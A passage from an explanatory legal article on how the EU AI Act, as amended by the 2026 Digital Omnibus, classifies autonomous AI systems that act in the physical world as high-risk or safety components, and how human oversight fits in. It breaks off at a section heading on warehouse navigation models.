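# Autonomous AI in the physical world under the EU AI Act: high-risk classification and human oversight

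## What do "AI system", "autonomy" and "high-risk" mean in the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It imposes few or no duties for most systems. Most of its obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, including a requirement that people be able to oversee the system while it runs. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before any of the high-risk duties began to apply.

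The Act covers software that ranks job applicants as well as machines that act on the physical world, such as a warehouse robot, a pump that doses a drug, or a controller that opens a valve in a water plant. How strictly the Act regulates these machines depends only loosely on how much they do on their own. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on what its maker intends it for and on which product-safety laws already apply to it. Autonomy is part of the Act's definition of an AI system, but a low level is enough to meet the definition. The degree of autonomy also matters in designing human oversight.

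### Which texts bind

The articles and annexes of the Act are binding law. The recitals, numbered paragraphs before the articles, explain what the legislators meant. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) describes the recital on the definition of AI as non-binding interpretative guidance. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also publishes non-binding guidelines on how it reads particular articles. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

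Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification will still influence how regulators assess a given system. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, says national authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need documented reasons to defend its choice.

### The definition of an AI system

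Article 3(1) defines an AI system in one long sentence. The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 amendment left it alone, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split the sentence into seven elements:

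- The system runs on a machine.
- It operates with varying levels of autonomy.
- It may adapt after deployment.
- It has objectives, explicit or implicit.
- It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
- Those outputs are things such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
- The outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments".

A system need not show every element throughout both its building and its use.

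Recital 12 describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention. The Commission's guidelines place systems on a scale from fully manual operation to operation with no human involvement, and exclude only fully manual systems from the definition. A system that needs a person to enter data but then produces a result by itself qualifies, because nobody controlled or exactly specified that result. So does an expert system that takes in a person's answers and returns a recommendation. Both qualify even though they move nothing and a person may read and reject everything they produce. Nearly any software that computes an answer would therefore pass the autonomy test, while a crane that a driver steers with levers from start to finish would fail it.

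The definition therefore sets only a minimum level of autonomy, which a spam filter and a driverless truck both meet. According to the Commission, providers should consider the degree of autonomy later, when they design human oversight and other measures against risk.

Inference matters much more in deciding which machines are AI systems. A welding arm on a car line that repeats positions, speeds and pauses set by engineers, with no one on the factory floor, is autonomous in ordinary speech. It is not an AI system under the Act, because Recital 12 excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". An arm that looks into a bin of jumbled parts and plans its own grasp is different, because its software derives a grip that no engineer specified. The European Commission gives a grasping robot arm as an example of an AI system based on reinforcement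 learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Both arms can break a person's wrist, but the definition depends on how their movements are produced, not on how hard they hit.

Systems that fall between the two arms are harder to classify. The guidelines recognise two families of inference technique: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded. The second family includes search and optimisation methods. But the guidelines also exclude systems that merely speed up or approximate traditional optimisation methods, with linear regression as an example, because such systems have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output. An industrial robot that finds a collision-free path by searching a geometric model, with a cost function that engineers wrote by hand, could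 arguably fall on either side of the definition. The Commission says to assess each system on its own characteristics and not to apply the definition mechanically, so the maker of such a path planner would be unwise to assume that it falls outside the Act.

Adaptiveness is optional, since the Act provides only that an AI system "may" exhibit it. A robot whose model stays fixed after it leaves the factory is still an AI system. Under Recital 12, an AI system can be part of a product without being physically inside it, so the definition covers planning software that directs warehouse carts from a remote server as well as software on the carts themselves. The definition's closing phrase gives effects on physical environments no more weight than effects on virtual ones.

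### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The company that sells an AI-controlled infusion pump is a provider, and the hospital that uses it is a deployer. A homeowner who uses a robot mower is neither, but a landscaping firm that uses the same mower is a deployer. An organisation can be both, as when a water company builds its own valve controller and puts it into service for its own use.

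The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe three situations in which a deployer or distributor may take on a provider's obligations under Article 25(1): it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of a system that is not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The Act classifies a system by its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. The intended purpose differs from the system's internal objectives. For example, a gripping system's objective may be to maximise successful grasps, while its intended purpose is to sort parcels in a depot where people also work.

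This gives the provider considerable influence over how its own product is classified, because it writes the documents and makes the first assessment, under the authorities' supervision. The European Commission tries to limit that influence in its draft. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission treats the intended purpose as including them, particularly if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding such uses in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. On this reading, a company that advertised a humanoid robot for any job in any workplace would struggle to rely on such an exclusion.

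The Act separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For a versatile robot, it could be hard to distinguish a foreseeable use that the marketing invites from a foreseeable misuse that the provider never intended. The draft addresses this by requiring clear, concrete and consistent limits across all the provider's materials.

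### The risk tiers and the two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. None of the nine bans depends on whether a machine moves or how independently it does so. The Commission's examples of the second level, high risk, include AI safety components in transport infrastructure and in robot-assisted surgery. Limited-risk systems face transparency duties, and the Act leaves minimal-risk systems unregulated. General-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie many applications, have separate rules that depend on their capabilities.

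An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways, neither of which refers to its level of autonomy. The first, in Article 6(1), is based on product-safety law and has two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product (roughly, a part that guards against harm or whose failure would endanger people or property). That law must also require an independent body to check the product before sale, which the Act calls third-party conformity assessment. The second, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) names biometrics, employment, access to essential services, critical infrastructure, migration and the administration of justice among the areas in Annex III. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III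 systems that do not materially influence a decision.

### What high-risk status brings

Once a system is in the class, Article 8 requires it to meet the requirements in the seven articles that follow:

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider identifies, evaluates and reduces risks throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10, data governance:** the data for training, validation and testing must meet quality criteria.
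- **Article 11, technical documentation:** the provider must be able to demonstrate compliance on paper.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system logs events automatically.
- **Article 13, transparency:** deployers receive the information they need to understand and use the system properly.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** the design must allow people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
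- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system must perform reliably and withstand errors and attacks.

Human oversight is one of several requirements, and the others support it. Without logs and a description of the system's limits, a supervisor has little basis for deciding when to press the stop button.

How these requirements apply to a high-risk product depends on whether it falls under Section A or Section B of Annex I. They apply directly to products under Section A, though a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit some of them where the product's own law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly and any equivalent requirements have to come through the product's own legislation.

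### The Digital Omnibus on AI and the current dates

The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI. It is dated 8 July 2026 and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It amended the AI Act and the EU's machinery and civil aviation regulations. Among other changes, it rewrote the definition of a safety component. According to its recitals, compliance was more burdensome than legislators had expected because technical standards were late and national authorities and assessment bodies were slow to be set up.

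A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical specification with a reference in the Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. The standards for high-risk systems are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still under development.

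The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, the Act does not require providers of high-risk robots or controllers to meet Articles 8 to 15, but product-safety law still applies.

### The status of the draft classification guidelines

The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, after missing a February 2026 deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Lewis Silkin (2026) called them the most detailed material the Commission had published on the subject. The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and, according to Secure Privacy, plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

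There was no sign by early December that the guidelines had been adopted. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not mention them in its account of the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, which brings together the member states' representatives. *Notes from the IAPP Europe* (Pliauškaitė), published on 3 December, does not mention them in its review of November's digital policy either. The text remains a draft, and the Commission issued it seven weeks before the date of the Omnibus, so readers need to check its passages about safety components against the new definition.

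## Does acting autonomously in the physical world make an AI system high-risk by itself?

Acting autonomously in the physical world does not by itself make an AI system high-risk. Neither of the two routes to high-risk classification in Article 6 has a threshold of autonomy or a special rule for machines that move. A robot that chooses its own path around a warehouse unsupervised can fall outside the high-risk class, while software that only ranks job applicants will usually fall inside it.

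The July 2026 amendment made this more explicit. Article 6(1a), a new paragraph in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, lists functions that do not make an AI system a safety component if the system serves only their non-safety aspects. The list includes automation, convenience and performance optimisation, so taking over a task from a person is not enough to make a system a safety component. The recitals of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explain that the old definition was unclear and risked covering more systems than the level of risk justified. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Many autonomous machines may therefore still be high-risk, but because of the danger if they fail rather than because they are autonomous.

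In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission says that AI used in a farm drone or robot to forecast yields or optimise irrigation is not a safety component unless its failure could endanger people or property. It says AI that chooses which areas of a field to spray with chemicals may be one, because it might not account for someone standing nearby. Both programs could run on the same driverless vehicle with the same degree of autonomy, but only a spraying error is likely to poison a bystander.

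### Where the Act does mention autonomy

Autonomy matters at four points in the Act, but none of them makes a system high-risk. The definition of an AI system requires some autonomy, though so little that a spam filter has enough. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures for a high-risk system to match its risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Recital 47 and Article 7(2) relate more closely to classification.

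Recital 47 is the passage that comes closest to singling out robots. It begins with the general point that AI can harm people's health and safety, particularly when it works as a safety component, and then gives examples. The European Commission's *Recital 47*, the official text as published by the Commission's information service, states that "increasingly autonomous robots" in factories and personal care should be able to operate safely in complex environments. This sets a goal for robots without specifying which ones are high-risk, and recitals are not binding. The wording can naturally be read as a hint that more autonomy means more risk, and the legislators may well have thought so. However, the next sentence also calls for reliable and accurate diagnostic systems and "systems supporting human decisions", which by their description leave the action to a person. The recital thus includes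 both autonomous robots and advisory systems as examples of products whose software can hurt people.

The European Commission's draft guidelines quote Recital 47 to explain why the product-safety route exists, but the quotation stops just before the recital mentions robots. The Commission concludes that the route should cover AI that affects the safety of products the EU already regulates, without placing needless burdens on low-risk products. This rationale is narrower than a concern about autonomous machines.

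The draft comes closest to using autonomy where it discusses malfunctions. The Commission decides whether a malfunction would endanger people by looking at the product's hazards and at "the degree of influence the AI system exercises over those hazards". A controller that alone decides how far a steam valve opens has more influence than one whose suggestion an engineer can ignore, so the level of autonomy can be evidence here. But autonomy does not create the hazard. A controller that runs a fountain's coloured lights without human help has complete influence over them, but the lights are harmless.

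### The power to add uses to Annex III

Only Article 7 of the Act links autonomy to which systems count as high-risk. It empowers the Commission to add or modify uses in Annex III through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. The system must be intended for an area that Annex III already covers, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of systems already listed.

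The Commission must weigh eleven criteria when it judges that risk. *Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes among them "the extent to which the AI system acts autonomously", together with the possibility for a human to override a decision or recommendation that may lead to harm. Autonomy and the possibility of human override are separate properties. A floor-cleaning robot may work alone for hours and still stop when someone presses a button. A system that only advises a control-room operator may be hard to override in practice if its advice arrives two seconds before the operator has to act. Because the criterion includes "recommendations", it also covers software that never acts.

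Another criterion is whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome, given the technical means available. The legislators added that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. Those are the only harms that matter for extending Annex III, so the criterion gives physical harm no extra weight. A crushed hand and an unlawful refusal of a benefit both count as hard to reverse.

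Other criteria can weigh against listing autonomous machines. The Commission must consider a system's benefits, including possible improvements in product safety, which an automatic brake that acts without waiting for the driver could plausibly provide. It must also consider how far existing EU law already prevents or minimises the risk. Some product-safety law applies to most robots, but there may be none that covers a novel scoring program. The Act does not assign weights to the eleven criteria, so a high degree of autonomy could change the outcome of a close case but could not decide a case by itself.

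The requirement to stay within the existing areas limits the European Commission's power to add high-risk uses more than the criteria do. Most of the eight areas concern decisions about people, such as hiring, policing and asylum. Machines that do physical work fit most easily under critical infrastructure, where the Commission could perhaps add robots that repair live gas mains. A robot that cooks in a private kitchen fits none of the eight areas, however independent or dangerous it is. Only the legislators could create a ninth area for it.

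The Commission has not yet extended the list of high-risk uses, which the Act requires it to review every year. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission concluded in a report published on 22 May 2026 that amendments would be premature, partly because its own classification guidelines were still in preparation. It named several matters to watch, including therapy chatbots, software that develops or distributes malware, and proposals to widen the critical infrastructure entry to systems that keep infrastructure reliable and running. Widening that entry could bring more physical controllers onto the list. Addleshaw Goddard does not mention the autonomy of robots among the matters to watch.

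The Commission may not be able to use this power for another year, since Article 7 begins to apply to Annex III on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The article also lets the Commission remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, taking the same criteria into account. Effective human override could count in favour of removal, but only for the use as a whole, so a single maker could not invoke it for one well-supervised product.

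### The argument that physical autonomy is a danger in itself

Many people's intuition is that a machine acting alone among people ought to be high-risk almost by definition. The argument behind that intuition has four premises:

1. A machine that moves can injure a body directly.
2. It acts faster than a person can react.
3. People often cannot undo a bodily injury.
4. The more the machine does alone, the fewer chances anyone has to correct a mistake before it does harm.

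If all four premises hold, a system that acts autonomously in the physical world should be treated more strictly than one that only produces text or scores. Two cases challenge the premises. One is a chatbot that tells people how much of a drug to take but takes no physical action itself. The other is a robot that moves boxes on its own in a locked hall where nobody works.

An AI system can cause bodily harm without direct physical contact, and the ability to make contact does not by itself make harm likely. If a chatbot misplaces a decimal point and recommends 50 milligrams of morphine instead of 5, the patient may stop breathing, just as if a faulty pump had delivered the dose. The fact that a person gave the dose matters for blame but makes little difference to the patient. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A robot may be heavy enough to break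 a leg, but in a locked hall with no people inside, the probability of injury is close to zero.

The premise about speed is sound for machines near people, because a robot arm can finish its swing before a bystander has stepped back. In an empty hall, a fast robot endangers only the stock. A chatbot's wrong dosage advice takes minutes or hours to cause harm, because someone has to read it, measure the dose and swallow it, and they may reconsider in that time. But one chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people in a day, while a robot can harm only people nearby. Article 7(2) lists the ability to affect multiple persons among its criteria, and the chatbot is worse on that criterion.

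Whether a harm is permanent depends on the injury or spill, regardless of whether an AI system caused it through physical movement or text. If someone overdoses after following a chatbot's advice, any resulting brain damage is as permanent as a hand crushed by a robot. Boxes that a robot knocks over can be put back on the shelf, unless they contained solvent that spilled.

**The chance to correct.** This is the best of the four premises because it is the only one about autonomy itself. Unlike the robot's actions, the chatbot's answers pass through a person before they can cause harm. How much protection that person provides depends on what they know. A hospital pharmacist would probably notice that 50 milligrams is the wrong dose. A man looking after his mother at home asked the chatbot because he did not know the right dose, so he can override the answer but has no basis for doing so. No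 one can correct the robot's mistakes in the hall, but few of them matter.

If workers enter the hall to pick orders, all four premises apply, even though the robot's software and autonomy haven't changed. The robot can hit someone quickly, the injury may be permanent, and nobody intervenes between its decision and the impact. Autonomy seems to make an existing hazard more likely to cause harm, but the hazard has to come from something else, such as the weight of the machine or the people within its reach.

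The Act treats the two cases roughly in line with this analysis. A chatbot whose provider intends it to guide treatment would probably count as a medical device. If medical-device law also requires an outside check, the chatbot is high-risk, even though a person performs every physical step. A route planner sold only for locked, empty halls is hard to classify as high-risk, since its failure would not endanger anyone's health. Its failure could still damage the stock, though, and the definition of a safety component mentions property, so this is not entirely certain. If the provider sells the same planner for halls where people work, its failure could endanger them, and the next question is whether the law covering the product requires an outside check. The provider's stated context of use matters more here than who is in a particular building on a given day.

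### Adding a human, or removing one

According to the European Commission, putting a person at the controls does not keep a system out of the high-risk class under the Annex III route. Classification there depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use, and the Commission says human involvement changes neither the purpose nor the area of use. Addleshaw Goddard also reads the passage to mean that human intervention does not by itself take a system out of scope.

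An AI system that keeps the pressure in a gas network within safe limits is a safety component in the supply of gas, which is a listed high-risk use. Requiring an engineer to approve every adjustment does not change that classification. Software that plans the holiday rota for the gas company's gardeners also does not become a safety component if the company stops checking the rota.

Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status. If having a supervisor removed that status, a maker could add one and then have no duty under the Act to give the supervisor working controls or adequate information. Makers with the weakest supervision would benefit most. On the Commission's reading, a maker can't avoid these duties by adding a supervisor, because supervision is part of complying with the law.

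However, Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The European Commission accepts that the type and degree of human involvement can help show that a system's task is minor in this sense. Adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough to earn the exemption. A tool that puts old inspection reports in order before an engineer starts an assessment might qualify. If the provider redesigns the tool to make the assessment itself, the exemption no longer applies. The tool then becomes high-risk because its task has grown, even though the same change removed a human from the assessment.

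The Commission limits its statement to Annex III and says nothing similar about the product-safety route, under which many robots and pumps will have to be classified. The two conditions for that route, in Article 6(1), do not mention human involvement, so having a supervisor does not exempt a system. Supervision could still matter indirectly, by affecting whether a failure would endanger anyone. The Commission says that a merely theoretical possibility of failure is not enough. Suppose the software in an infusion pump proposes a flow rate and a nurse has to confirm it. The maker could argue that the nurse will catch errors, so a malfunction endangers nobody. The argument would be stronger if the nurse first calculated the rate independently, and weak if the nurse saw only a number and a confirm button. A maker who relies on this argument is taking a risk, because none of the Commission's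 examples of safety components depends on whether a person checks the output.

The draft treats AI agents, systems that plan and carry out chains of linked actions, like other AI systems. When several AI systems work together and their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision, the European Commission assesses them as one system, so a maker cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a task into modules that each look harmless. The Commission extends this to agentic systems, but only if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Classification therefore depends on purpose, even for software sold on its ability to act alone. For example, a waterworks could have one agent forecasting demand, a second setting pressure limits and a third opening valves. If together they act as a safety component in the supply of water, the three agents count as one high-risk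 system.

### How the EU came to classify by product and use

In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling on the Commission to propose civil law rules on robotics. It described a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control. It proposed that liability should depend partly on the degree of autonomy, so that whoever trained a more autonomous robot would bear more responsibility. It also suggested a special legal status as "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The resolution was mainly about who pays after an accident and did not sort products into risk classes before sale, but it gave autonomy legal consequences that were later left out of the AI Act.

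The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 shifted the focus to how AI is used. It proposed classifying an application as high-risk if significant risks were likely both in its sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and from its particular use within that sector. The White Paper gave the example of a hospital's appointment system, where a flaw would not normally justify heavy regulation. It listed human oversight as a requirement for high-risk applications, with a stop button in a driverless car as one illustration. Oversight thus became a requirement that follows from high-risk classification, and it remains one.

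The Commission's proposal of April 2021 replaced the general test with lists. It distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks, as European Parliament Research recounts, and the high-risk tier already had the two routes that exist now. Neither the proposed definition of an AI system nor the proposed criteria for extending the list mentioned autonomy. Parliament and the Council added it to both during their negotiations. The legislators thus considered autonomy as a legal concept and chose to put it in the definition, where almost every system satisfies it, and among the criteria for future additions to the list. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Menaf Sedik and Christakis (2024), in *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*.

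Part of the explanation is that the EU already had extensive product law with its own classes of risk. The European Commission notes in its draft that the AI Act does not determine or change a product's risk profile and builds on the classification in each sector. A separate ranking of machines by autonomy would have conflicted with that law. Another part is that robots were slow to arrive. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* observes that they have not spread through public and social spaces as quickly or as widely as people expected. It describes the EU's machinery regulation as a "limited and conservative fulfilment" of Parliament's 2017 vision, which had covered hospitals, care homes and public spaces.

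### Should autonomy be a test?

Factories used to protect people from industrial robots largely by keeping them apart, with fences and locked cells. Roßkopf, in *Human-Centred Robotics and the EU AI Act*, describes an industry in which the two are expected to collaborate closely, and says that building the necessary autonomous systems goes well beyond the usual concerns of machine learning. Without a fence, a person's safety depends in large part on the robot's own decisions. The best case for an autonomy test is that this is a new kind of dependence on the machine, which a law on AI should address directly.

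The supporter can add that lists become outdated. A humanoid robot sold for general household work has no single use that a legislator could write down in advance, but an inspector could examine its autonomy regardless of how it is marketed. EU vehicle law already has a legal test based on human supervision. It distinguishes automated vehicles, which still need a driver to intervene at times, from fully automated ones, which need no driver supervision. The Act itself treats autonomy as relevant to extending the list and to designing oversight, so it is at least odd that autonomy has no bearing on whether a given product is high-risk today.

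Opponents of an autonomy test can reply that it would classify the wrong machines as high-risk. A robot vacuum cleaner works alone every day and usually does little harm. An AI system that only advises a crane driver where to lower a ten-tonne load is far more dangerous when it is wrong, even though the driver operates the crane. The test would also be a poor guide to the harms that led legislators to put recruitment and credit scoring in Annex III, because a person often signs the final decision in those areas.

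Autonomy is also hard to measure. A delivery robot may steer itself along the pavement, get help from a remote operator at a crossing, and let the customer open the lid. Its level of autonomy changes several times per trip and differs between steering and unlocking. Vehicle law can use a few categories because driving is one task, traditionally supervised by one person. A general test would have to cover surgical tools, valves and toys, and the threshold would probably still depend on the product.

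The most serious objection to basing the high-risk class on autonomy is that it would create bad incentives. The easiest way to avoid the class would be to add a confirmation button and have an employee press it without much thought. The machine would be no safer, and it might be less safe if the designers removed an automatic stop to lower its autonomy score. Protective functions often have to act without a human because a human would react too late, so a test that penalised them for this would discourage some of the most useful automation.

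On balance, the objections show that autonomy should not replace the present test. They are much weaker against the more modest proposal that autonomy should prompt a closer look at machines without a fixed purpose. The European Commission's strict reading of broad marketing claims partly does this, but it only helps if the dangerous use is on a list. A household robot might drop a pan of boiling water on a child, but that risk does not bring it under Annex III, even if its marketing promises every domestic task. Whether the Act classes such a robot as high-risk depends on the product-safety route.

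## When does an AI system that moves or controls something count as a safety component?

The first condition of the product-safety route is that the AI system is either a product covered by an Annex I law or a safety component of such a product. The second condition, an outside check before sale, matters only for systems that meet the first.

The European Commission's draft classification guidelines treat an AI system as a product in its own right when it comes onto the market independently, has its own intended purpose and falls directly under an Annex I law. Some machinery software meets these criteria. Such a system meets the first condition whether or not it has a safety function. Most of the AI in a moving machine is a component, such as the model that recognises objects or the controller that sets a motor's speed. It is a component whether it ships inside the machine or arrives later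 as a software update.

### The two limbs of the definition

Under Article 3(14), a component of a product or AI system is a safety component if it "fulfils a safety function" for that product or system, or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The Act did not explain what a safety function was until July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council added that a component has one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.

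Whether an AI system has a safety function depends on its intended purpose. According to Recital 7 of the Digital Omnibus, the provider determines that purpose, and building AI into a regulated product does not by itself give the AI a safety function. A camera system sold to stop a robot when someone walks into its cell has a safety function, even if it works badly. The Commission's draft gives other examples, including software that detects wear in safety-related parts, software that blocks a machine from starting when it behaves abnormally, and software that supervises another safety system. Most of these systems watch a machine and intervene, rather than doing its ordinary work.

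The failure limb depends on the consequences of a failure. The Commission describes the provider's control over the outcome as high under the function limb and lower under the failure limb. For the function limb, it expects an authority to read the instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. For the failure limb, it expects the authority to examine the system's architecture and its failure modes and effects, meaning how each part can fail and what happens when it does. A provider can quickly rewrite its promotional material, but to change the answer under the failure limb, it usually has to change the machine or the place where people use it.

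Several product laws have their own definitions of a safety component. The Commission says that only the definition in Article 3(14) counts for classification under the AI Act, so a robot maker that has already determined whether a system is a safety component under machinery law has to assess it again under Article 3(14).

### Why the failure limb catches most machines that act

Companies mostly build machines to get work done. A picking arm is for picking and a crop sprayer is for spraying, and a maker can describe both honestly without mentioning safety. The danger comes from doing the job wrong. The function limb catches the AI that guards a machine, while the AI that drives it usually comes in, if at all, through the failure limb. The European Commission's examples follow this pattern:

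| AI system | Purpose | What a failure could do | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of people in a robot cell, triggering a stop or slowdown | Prevent injury | Leave the robot moving near a person | Yes, by function |
| Lift door timing and obstacle detection | Run the lift efficiently | Injure a passenger | Can be, by failure |
| Lane assistance in a car | Improve the user's experience | Steer the car into a collision | Can be, by failure |
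| Choice of where to spray crops | Use chemicals efficiently | Expose someone nearby | Can be, by failure |
| Combustion control in a household gas appliance | Save energy | Cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion | Yes, if the appliance's design allows this |
| Heating schedule based on household habits | Save energy | Leave the home cold or raise the bill | No |

The two heating systems are the most useful pair to compare because both exist to save energy and could run in the same house. The scheduling system only affects when the heating comes on, whereas combustion control affects how the gas burns, and a mistake there can poison the occupants.

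The Commission's answer for combustion control also depends on how the appliance is built. If a mechanical cut-off closed the gas supply before carbon monoxide could build up, the same software might not be a safety component. The Commission also notes that thermostats, smart door locks and child locks can count as safety components, particularly where children or vulnerable people use them. If a heating schedule fails in January, a student will be uncomfortable, but a frail ninety-year-old could end up in hospital. The "no" in the last row therefore holds only if cold causes nothing worse than discomfort, which a provider that sells to care homes could not safely assume.

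### What counts as failure and as endangerment

The Commission reads "failure or malfunctioning" broadly, to include wrong outputs (both missed detections and false alarms), loss of function, performance that drifts over time, and late outputs. The cause can be a programming error or an external factor, such as input data in a format the developers did not expect. For example, a vision model fails in this sense if it correctly recognises a child half a second after the car needed to brake.

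With its crop-spraying example, the Commission goes further and seems to count a missing capability as a failure. If a sprayer covers exactly the weeds its developers trained it to find while a farm worker is standing among them, it has arguably done what they designed it to do. This broader view of failure matters for autonomous machines because many of their accidents are likely to come from situations that nobody designed for, with no part broken.

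The Commission rules out merely theoretical failures, but it is less clear about how likely the danger must be. In one paragraph it describes a failure that "would" endanger someone, and in another a failure that "could". Article 6(1b) uses "would". The difference could determine whether a controller counts as a safety component if its dangerous fault appears once in many years of operation.

The Commission uses "endangerment" to mean an increase in hazard, and gives three ways an AI system might cause this. The system can put a product into an unsafe state or keep it there, for example when a factory robot's arm swings outside its marked area. It can prevent a protective response, such as by suppressing a stop signal. Or it can enable a hazardous operation, such as unlocking a gate while a saw blade is still turning. Harm to health includes temporary injury and serious psychological trauma,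 and harm to property includes loss and damage. Reputational harm, purely financial loss, minor drops in service and inconvenience without a safety hazard do not count.

The Commission sets no minimum severity of harm in these passages. A tabletop robot that can pinch a finger increases a hazard in some sense, and a pinched finger is an injury. The Commission says that most smart home appliances fall outside the definition because their failure is unlikely to endanger anyone. But its examples are thermostats, washing machines, air purifiers, refrigerators and televisions, none of which moves around a home, so makers of light domestic robots have little guidance.

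### What Article 6(1a) excludes and Article 6(1b) brings back

Two of the three paragraphs that the Digital Omnibus inserted into Article 6 settle what counts as a safety component. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if it is used "solely" for "non-safety related" aspects of user assistance, product performance, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any AI system whose failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".

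The word "solely" limits the exclusion. Software that decides which of forty warehouse robots should fetch a shelf qualifies for the exclusion because it serves only efficiency. A model that shortens a robot's route and also steers it around people does not qualify, because steering around people is a safety function. Developers who use a single neural network to turn camera images directly into wheel commands may find the exclusion hard to use at all, since they have no separate module that serves only efficiency.

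The other limit is the phrase "non-safety related", which Recital 7 and Article 6(1a) use slightly differently. The recital applies it only to quality control, so a reader could conclude that automation as such is never a safety function. Article 6(1a), which is the binding text, applies it to the whole list, so automation that does concern safety can still count as a safety component. Emergency braking, for example, automates something a driver used to do, but its purpose is to prevent a crash.

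Read together with the definition, Article 6(1a) can exclude only AI systems whose failure would endanger property alone. A system that fits the exclusion has no safety function, because its only uses are unrelated to safety. If its failure would endanger people, Article 6(1b) reverses the exclusion. If its failure would endanger neither people nor property, it was never a safety component.

### Property

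The definition in Article 3(14) refers to "persons or property", but Article 6(1b) refers only to "health and safety". For example, an autonomous forklift might drive into a rack of televisions at night, in a locked hall that no one can enter. Because this failure damages property, the forklift's driving software meets the part of the definition that covers failures. If the software only automates transport, it also seems to fit the exclusion in Article 6(1a). Article 6(1b) does not obviously reverse that exclusion, because no one's health or safety is at risk.

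On one reading, the software does not count as a safety component. The legislators wrote "persons or property" twice in the amended definition but left property out of a paragraph they inserted by the same regulation. Courts often treat such differences as deliberate. This reading also gives Article 6(1a) a practical effect, since it would otherwise exclude almost nothing.

The opposite reading relies on Recital 7, under which "safety component" should cover AI that could harm the health and safety of "persons or property". On this view, "health and safety" in Article 6(1b) is shorthand for the health and safety of persons or property. A supporter could add that driving a two-tonne machine past expensive goods is not a "non-safety related" aspect of automation, so Article 6(1a) would not apply. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial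 intelligence* (2026), a summary of the text that Parliament adopted in June, has the same gap, because it describes the definition as covering risks to people or property but excludes optimising functions if their failure poses no "health or safety risks".

The first reading fits the wording of the articles better, but the recital is a real obstacle and no court has ruled on the question. The answer affects few machines, because one heavy enough to wreck a rack can usually also hit a person. It matters most for equipment that works where people cannot go, such as sealed storage halls. Until someone settles the point, a provider that relies on the exclusion there needs good evidence that nobody, including cleaners and repair crews, can be present while the machine is running.

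### A navigation model in a warehouse robot

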